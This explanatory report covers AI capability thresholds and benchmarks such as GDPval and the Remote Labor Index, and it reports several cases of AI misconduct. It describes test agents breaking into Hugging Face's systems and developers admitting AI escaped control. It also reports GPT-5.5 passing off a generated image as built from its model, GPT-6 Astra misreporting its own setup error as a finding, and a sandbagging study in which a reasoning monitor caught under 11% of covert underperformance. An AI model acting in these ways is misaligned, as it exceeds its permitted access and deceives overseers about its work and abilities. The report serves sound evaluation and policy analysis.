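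It first changed how OpenAI handled the model internally. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated its test environments and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules. It extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and kept staff on call to stop suspicious runs. Before wider internal use, the model also had to pass tests of whether it stays within its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

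The same post describes a two-week pause in some training, which followed a separate incident rather than the rating. In that incident, which didn't involve Astra, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The rating delayed Astra's public release and restricted what users could do, but the model still launched only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a rollout first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. The public version would review code for security and patch flaws, but it would refuse to write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Automated monitors could also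 pause a user's task, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI had a rule to halt development, but it didn't stop all work on Astra. It let work that met the new controls continue, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August it was still describing a revision as future work. The rule requires a halt only "until we have specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had published a list of controls by then, which arguably satisfied the rule. But the rule's wording and spirit seem to call for a standard that exists beforehand, and the rule does little to constrain a company that can write the standard while the model is waiting for release. The case that OpenAI didn't follow the rule is therefore stronger,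 although the controls themselves were substantial.

OpenAI has since applied the label again, rating both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity in their November system card (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached.

### Declaring a threshold as a precaution

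The August announcement about Astra was a precautionary declaration, in which a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold before it has shown that the model crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. OpenAI went further in December 2025, when it said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

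The main reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss from releasing such a model unprotected, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth applying when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If the safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss (both figures are made up), the developer should act once *p* exceeds 2%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4%. A developer who waited for 95% confidence, as a scientist might before announcing a discovery, would wait far too long.

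Tests also tend to underestimate a model's ability. An attacker may later find better prompts or tools than the testers used, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may also score badly on questions it could have answered. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers in its biology tests for the High threshold. On one test, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, above the warning mark of 80%.

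More worryingly, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide this, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the results don't show that it sandbags on its own, but they weaken any argument that a model is safe because its scores are low.

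Laboratory studies with human volunteers are also slow, while new models arrive every few months. OpenAI "precautionarily" treats Astra as High in biology because the model exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, and says further laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

Precautionary safeguards subject honest users to refusals and interruptions, and a developer that declares every model dangerous may find its warnings taken less seriously. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make such declarations, since "too powerful to release normally" flatters their product. For anyone tracking AI progress, it matters whether a developer is announcing a decision under uncertainty ("We are treating the model as High") or a finding ("the model meets the Critical threshold"). A forecasting question meant to require a finding would resolve too early if it counted a precautionary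 decision.

### Laws based on computing power and revenue

Existing laws mostly avoid judging whether AI matches an expert. They use quantities that a regulator can count.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to large developers and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

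A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is enough to trigger the European presumption but less than a fifth of California's threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, without testing a model, comparing it with an expert or deciding what "most tasks" means.

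Computing power is only a proxy for ability. As methods improve, developers can train a dangerous model with fewer operations, and a large but badly trained model may be harmless. The EU therefore lets a developer argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the figure. The underlying legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it compares the model with other AI, not with people.

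Expert-level ability still matters indirectly under these laws. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The computing and revenue figures therefore determine which companies must have capability thresholds, but the companies choose the thresholds themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law.

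### The proposed ban on superintelligence

A US bill from September 2026 would write the comparison with humans into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal. The first, which resembles a work threshold, covers any system that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second, a pure harm threshold, covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

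The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

Reason, a libertarian magazine, published an article in November 2026 objecting that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The definition of superintelligence in the sponsors' own summary gives the objection a good deal of support. "Human" performance could mean that of an average adult or a leading specialist, and a system only has to "match" it, not exceed it. Because the definition refers to "domains or tasks", an AI could qualify by doing many separate tasks even if it could not do any complete job, and the summary doesn't specify how many make a "broad range". On a natural reading, a current model that writes, translates, programs and solves mathematics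 problems better than most adults would qualify. The same model would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI if it fell short in a single occupation, so the sponsors' definition of superintelligence is easier to meet than the institute's definition of AGI.

The sponsors have described their target differently elsewhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes Sanders calling superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human", a far higher standard than matching people. It also reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If it does, the bill's first definition would probably already cover a product on sale.

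The ban also extends to systems that aren't superintelligent. Reason reports that the bill outlaws systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a prohibited ability. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability and the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. These traits are easier to test for than general intelligence, but a workable law would have to specify whether it bans models that could carry out a cyberattack or models that do so without permission. Astra clearly has the ability, and OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent its use.

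The sponsors support their case for a legal limit with admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. They say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. They also quote the developers' earlier promises to stop, including OpenAI's to "halt further development", and argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI had paused some training and held back its largest planned run weeks before the announcement. But the case for a legal limit doesn't depend on it, because OpenAI acted voluntarily, on terms it set itself, and could restart whenever it judged the risk acceptable.

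A broad definition is also a precaution, because a ban that applied only after someone had proved a system superintelligent might come too late. The analogy with the companies' declarations is imperfect, though, because a developer that wrongly declares a threshold reached loses some time and money and can reverse the decision, while a wrong reading of this bill could send an engineer to prison. The bill's terms therefore need to be much clearer than those of a voluntary framework. The sponsors could specify the reference human, list the domains, and say whether the test applies to the model alone or to the model with its tools. Later, in November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research already describes something close to this,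 and banning it would not require deciding when a machine has matched humanity in general.

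## How does AI output compare with experts' output on single tasks?

The most direct way to compare AI with professionals is a blind pairwise comparison, in which both do the same task and another professional judges whose work is better without knowing which is which. This method doesn't require a single right answer, so it suits legal memos and slide decks as well as calculations. The best-known such test is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025.

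### How GDPval works

In *GDPVAL*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues write that OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. In each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the tasks as digital or not.

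GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, software developers and registered nurses, but also concierges, order clerks and private detectives. An "expert" is therefore someone with experience in one of these occupations, whether or not it requires much training. The tasks cover only work done mainly on a computer, so the nursing tasks leave out bedside care.

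Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted about 10% of applicants. The professionals based each task on their own work and supplied a request and a finished deliverable. Reviewers checked each task an average of five times. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn two reference files into an illustrated procedure for managing reservations. In another, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band.

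According to the paper, an average task takes a professional seven hours. Its table for the released tasks gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five, so a few very long tasks raise the average. The authors estimated the times themselves, and other professionals checked them.

A professional from the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and reference files and ranking the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. For the launch results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Two graders judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, so individual verdicts partly reflect the grader's taste. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models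 often used em dashes.

### How the score treats ties

The win rate is the share of comparisons that the AI wins, with some credit *c* for each tie:

score = (wins + *c* × ties) / comparisons

Suppose a model has 80 wins, 40 ties and 100 losses on 220 tasks.

| Credit for a tie | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full ("wins plus ties") | (80 + 40) / 220 | 54.5% |
| Half | (80 + 20) / 220 | 45.5% |
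| None ("wins alone") | 80 / 220 | 36.4% |

OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as wins, and OpenAI treats 50% as parity with the experts. By that rule this model has reached parity, although it lost 20 more comparisons than it won.

Half credit for ties is a better rule than full credit for judging parity. If the AI and the experts are equally good, wins should equal losses, and half credit then gives exactly 50% however many ties there are. With 90 wins, 40 ties and 90 losses, full credit gives 59.1%, so an AI can score above 50% under that rule while its work is still worse than the experts'. Full credit is useful for measuring how often a client could receive the AI's work without getting something worse.

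People easily confuse the share of wins with the share of wins plus ties. Epoch AI, a research group, charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described a score of 47.6% as the share of times "the AI did better than an industry expert", but that figure also includes ties.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

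Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, achieved that score. GPT-5 scored 38.8% and the older GPT-4o 12.4%. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's preprint, originally said that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", but a later version corrected this to "just under half".

Scores then rose quickly. Arora (2025) discusses a score of 70.9% in connection with GPT-5.2 in *GDPVAL*, an independent review of the tasks. A 2026 conference poster by OpenAI's researchers, also called *GDPval*, puts several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74% wins plus ties. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 83%, according to the Argus Report. GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% by June, according to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). OpenAI has released more capable models since, so the best score is probably higher now.

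How ties are counted no longer decides whether AI has reached parity. If GPT-5.5's 84.9% includes ties, the model lost 15.1% of its comparisons. It therefore won more often than it lost unless almost 70% of its comparisons were ties, which is very unlikely. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it fell short of parity however ties are counted. The counting rule matters for models whose wins and ties total only slightly more than 50%.

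Small differences between models mean little on 220 tasks. If each task counted as one independent comparison, a score near 85% would have a margin of error of about five points. Grading each task several times reduces this margin only partly, because the tasks stay the same. The two-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could therefore be due to chance, but the 37-point gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be.

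### Results by sector, format and type of failure

The detailed breakdowns cover the launch models. The strongest came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. TechRadar reports that Claude led in eight of the nine sectors. The released set has about 25 tasks per sector and only five per occupation, so a ranking of occupations would be unreliable.

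Claude also did best on every file format except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Its advantage came from better visual layout in documents and slides. Different occupations produce different formats, so these results partly reflect the type of work. All the models scored highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Patwardhan and colleagues also used a model to sort the graders' written explanations into types of failure. The table gives each type as a share of all graded deliverables.

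| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing deliverables | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Missing content | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Missing visuals | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Unusable files | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

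Factual errors were much rarer than failures to deliver what the client had asked for. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but its failures add up to only about 18% of its deliverables. So in most of its losses, the graders didn't clearly cite any of these failures in their explanations, and may simply have preferred the expert's version.

A second group of professionals reviewed a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the expert's work. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% with catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They judged another 23% to be better than the expert's work. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker.

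GPT-5's work was at least as good as the expert's in about 39% of comparisons. If the rated sample was typical, its work was at least usable in about 82% (the 39%, plus 71% of the remaining 61%). This result is therefore far more impressive for a company that needs usable drafts than for one that needs expert-standard work.

OpenAI fixed some of the failures with a general prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check them before submitting. The share of agents that did this rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors also fell, but only from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. In a separate experiment, giving GPT-5 more time to reason added as much as 6.1 points. The launch scores therefore depend partly on how OpenAI ran the models.

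### GDPval-AA

Human grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 released tasks. Each model works as an agent with a command line and a web browser, and has up to 250 turns to finish. One of three AI judges, each from a different developer, then compares two models' deliverables without being told which model made which.

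Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, the expected score of A against B, with half credit for ties, is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

A 100-point gap gives the stronger model an expected score of 64%, and a 300-point gap gives it 85%. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), for example, the new model had an expected win rate of over 85% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

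In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The top three are practically tied, because each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points and a nine-point lead gives the higher-rated model an expected score of only 51% against the lower-rated one.

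These ratings compare the models only with each other, so they can't show whether any of them matches an expert. Elo uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model wouldn't change any predicted score. The current version fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points and rates the others relative to it. Claude Opus 5.5's rating means it should score about 82% against that model.

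In June, an earlier version of GDPval-AA set human performance at 1000, which put GPT-5.5 at 1531 and Claude Fable 5 at 1818 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Taken literally, GPT-5.5's Elo rating implies a score of about 95% against the experts, compared with 84.9% on GDPval. The two figures aren't fully comparable because GDPval-AA uses a different scaffold and AI judges, whose reliability is disputed. The 95% estimate also depends on results between models predicting results against people, which they may not do if the models share weaknesses.

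Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1932 points on 11 June, five days before the new version gave it 1818. The drop reflects a new scale and new judges, so it isn't evidence that the model got worse.

### Time and cost with a human reviewer

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much a professional would save by letting a model try a task first. The professional reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. Let *M* be the model's time, *R* the time for the review, *H* the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough. The expected time is:

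*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On the released tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and the paper gives its *w* as 39%. (The paper defines *w* as the share of deliverables rated better than the expert's, but 39% is so close to GPT-5's score for wins plus ties that it probably includes ties.) So *T* is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times faster than working alone. The same calculation with wages and computing costs makes the task 1.18 times cheaper. If the time and cost of reviewing and redoing the work are left out, GPT-5 appears 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper.

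If the professional instead keeps asking the model until the result is good enough, the expected time is (*M* + *R*) / *w*, or 291 minutes. That is 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper than working alone. This estimate assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, which is optimistic, because a model that fails a task once is probably more likely to fail it again. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the professional can tell the model what to fix and will get quicker at reviewing.

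With a single attempt, the model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*, which is about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. A perfect model would raise that to only 3.6 times, because the review would still take 109 minutes. As models improve, speeding up the review may therefore save more time than improving the models' work further.

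All these figures are calculations, and OpenAI didn't time professionals working this way. The calculations assume that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. But they also leave out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human's work, which makes the AI look worse than it should.

### What parity means

Parity on GDPval means professionals are as likely to prefer the AI's deliverable as an experienced colleague's when the request is complete. Graders rated 89% of the released requests as well specified. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the context. The experts' deliverables presumably came from the full requests, so the experiment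 doesn't show whether vague instructions hurt AI more than people.

Parity is an average, so AI can reach it while losing almost every comparison in some occupations. It also does not mean that AI has met the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition of AGI, because GDPval's reference human is one experienced professional whose percentile nobody has measured, and the released tasks cover only 208 of 1,470 relevant O*NET tasks (14%). The released tasks are also self-contained, so they leave out work such as negotiating with a client, and whole projects need a different kind of test.

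Even an AI that scores well above parity with experts has a reliability problem. If a lawyer gave it 20 tasks a week and it matched or beat a colleague's work 85% of the time, about three would be done worse than the colleague would have done them, and the lawyer would have to check all 20 to find them.

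## Can AI complete whole projects to a professional standard?

An architect's client needs a floor plan with the right dimensions, a 3D model that matches it and images that match the model. A mistake in any of these can make the rest unusable. Several benchmarks therefore test whether a client or employer would accept the AI's finished work. AI does much worse on most of them than on GDPval.

### The Remote Labor Index

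The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released it in October 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects come from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Its creators started with 550 projects and removed those that were incomplete, impossible to reproduce or below professional quality. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis.

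Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable, the price and the hours worked. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because some projects were very large. Only 10 projects are public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

Three reviewers compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". Each reviewer rates the work as failing, meeting or exceeding that standard, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work meets or exceeds the standard.

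This rule combines two standards that can conflict: whether a client would accept the work and whether it matches the expert's. Read literally, the rule fails a logo that is slightly worse than the freelancer's, even if the client would pay for it. If reviewers apply it literally, the automation rate understates how often clients would pay for the AI's work.

Scale Labs reports that the reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them (0.975² + 0.025²). The figure is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would agree about borderline work, which becomes more common as AI improves. In *Remote Labor Index*, part of a series of benchmark reviews, Epoch AI gives the test the verdict "Not enough info".

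*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent at the benchmark's launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5 succeeded on four. Some projects failed in more than one way. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, including some work that reviewers might expect from a child, and 35.7% were incomplete. Another 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

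### The rise from 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% (38 projects). The previous record was 4.17% (10 projects).

Early reports gave a slightly different figure for Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both put its rate at 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. Even if Fable 5 had failed all of them, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

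The Center and Scale's leaderboard now both give Fable 5's pass rate as 15.8%. The change from 16.1% is consistent with an incomplete run that was later finished. A rate of 16.1% is 35 passes out of 218 projects, and 15.8% is 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 would have passed three of the 22 missing projects.

In late July, the leaderboard listed no model newer than Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since then, so 15.8% is probably below what AI can do now. The score also has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points because it is based on 240 projects. Chance is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, but it could easily explain the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

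Both the models and the testers' setup improved between October and July. The spending limit for each agent rose from $30 per project at launch to $50 in July, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if the project needed one, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. The testers used the developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs.

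The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it also added a critic, a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. Adding the critic improved the results and helped the agents turn extra budget into better work.

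Nobody can say how much of the rise came from better models without rerunning the older ones in the new set-up. The scaffold made a large difference on another test, MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks in building financial models. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for it, OpenAI's Astra passes about 16% of tasks in Codex but only 8% in ChatGPT. Comparisons among the three July models are fairer, since all of them had a critic. Fable 5's larger budget mostly compensated for its higher price, because the Center chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach.

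### Would it pay to try the AI first?

Suppose a client gives every project to Fable 5 and hires a freelancer only when the result isn't good enough. If the projects it completes are of average value, the client saves 15.8% of $632.60, or about $100 per project, in freelancer fees. But Fable 5 may cost up to $150 per project, so the client would lose money if the AI always used its full budget. Opus 4.8 would save the client about $53 and cost $50 at its full budget, so the client would roughly break even.

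Actual spending is lower than these limits, which makes trying the AI first more attractive. But the client has to check every deliverable, and most will fail. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the AI would do much better than one who tried it on everything.

Checking the work can also be difficult. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. The Center also tried an automated grader in place of human reviewers, but it overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold.

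Fable 5 did better on that project. Another project was to redesign an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. The Center judged that a client would still have rejected its work on both projects, and on an animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

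### Why does the same model do so well on GDPval?

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed only 6.3% of projects on the RLI. Both tests compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, so different quality standards probably don't explain most of the gap. The greater length of RLI projects probably doesn't either, since the models did no worse on the ones that took people longer.

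The type of work is a more likely explanation. GDPval consists largely of office work such as memos, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce with code and text. Much of the RLI requires agents to operate design, video or audio software, then find faults by looking at or listening to the result. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use current agents' weakest skill.

Neither test is a representative sample of professional work. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by total wages, while the RLI depends on what freelancers sell on one website. The RLI also leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with the client, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a law firm, and the RLI to an animation studio.

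An automation rate of 15.8% also doesn't mean that AI could replace 15.8% of freelancers, whose job includes finding clients, agreeing with them on the work and handling complaints. But the test may underestimate AI in one respect, because a real client could ask for changes, and a round or two of revisions might make some of the rejected work acceptable.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can judge AI more directly by giving it the organisation's own work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate parts of his job. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he judged each result by whether it was good enough that he would want to use it. AI failed all the tasks he tried. One was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, and the AI transferred part of it but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho gave a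 10% chance that AI would manage this whole task by the end of 2026, and 50% by mid-2028.

Epoch expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, published in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch gave six models about as much context as a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

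Epoch then graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of its own staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch was happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

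In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, so their index scores would not have predicted this 17-point gap. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre, so a slightly lower bar would have changed that result.

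AI passed no task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, its pass rate can stay at zero while AI takes over more of the job. Anyone following these reports over time should therefore count the retired tasks too.

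The sample is also small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, Epoch, which set the standard itself. But Epoch has a real use for the work and knows what it would accept from an employee, which is an advantage over most tests.

### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

A model can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still miss the one that matters most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even if the experiment met many criteria, anyone who relied on it would have drawn a false conclusion, and Epoch would have had to rerun it.

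The criteria also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A score of 65% may therefore come mostly from the easier criteria, and doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the task. Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

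An average score is also a poor guide to how many tasks a model completed. Suppose one model scores 65% on every task, while another scores 100% on 65 tasks out of 100 and zero on the rest. Both average 65%, but only the second has completed any tasks. The share of tasks completed in full can be anywhere from zero to the average score. Fable 5.2, for example, averaged 82% at Epoch without completing any task in full.

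Full completion can also stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has 10 criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 10 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Treating the criteria as independent is a simplification, as it is for the steps of a long project, but the pattern matters for forecasting. Someone who tracked only the rate of full completion would see almost no progress until a model met about 65% of the criteria, and might then be surprised by how fast the rate rose.

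Partial credit is therefore better for tracking progress and for measuring how useful a draft is to someone who will finish the work, while full completion is better for judging whether AI can do the work alone. Requiring full completion can be too strict if the rubric includes details that a client wouldn't notice or that professionals often miss.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), shows how much the choice of score can matter. The UC Berkeley-led test covers non-physical work in 55 subfields across 13 industries. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The test has 1,490 task instances, though 323 were still awaiting quality control when the paper came out. Only 150 are public, and the team plans to replace these over time so that models can't learn the answers.

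Each agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. A program then scores the agent's output from 0 to 1 against an expert's reference or a rubric. Because a program does the scoring, the builders rejected tasks without a checkable result. They might ask an agent to recreate an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters, but not to "design an RPG game with monsters". One video task requires the agent to move a running cheetah into footage of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

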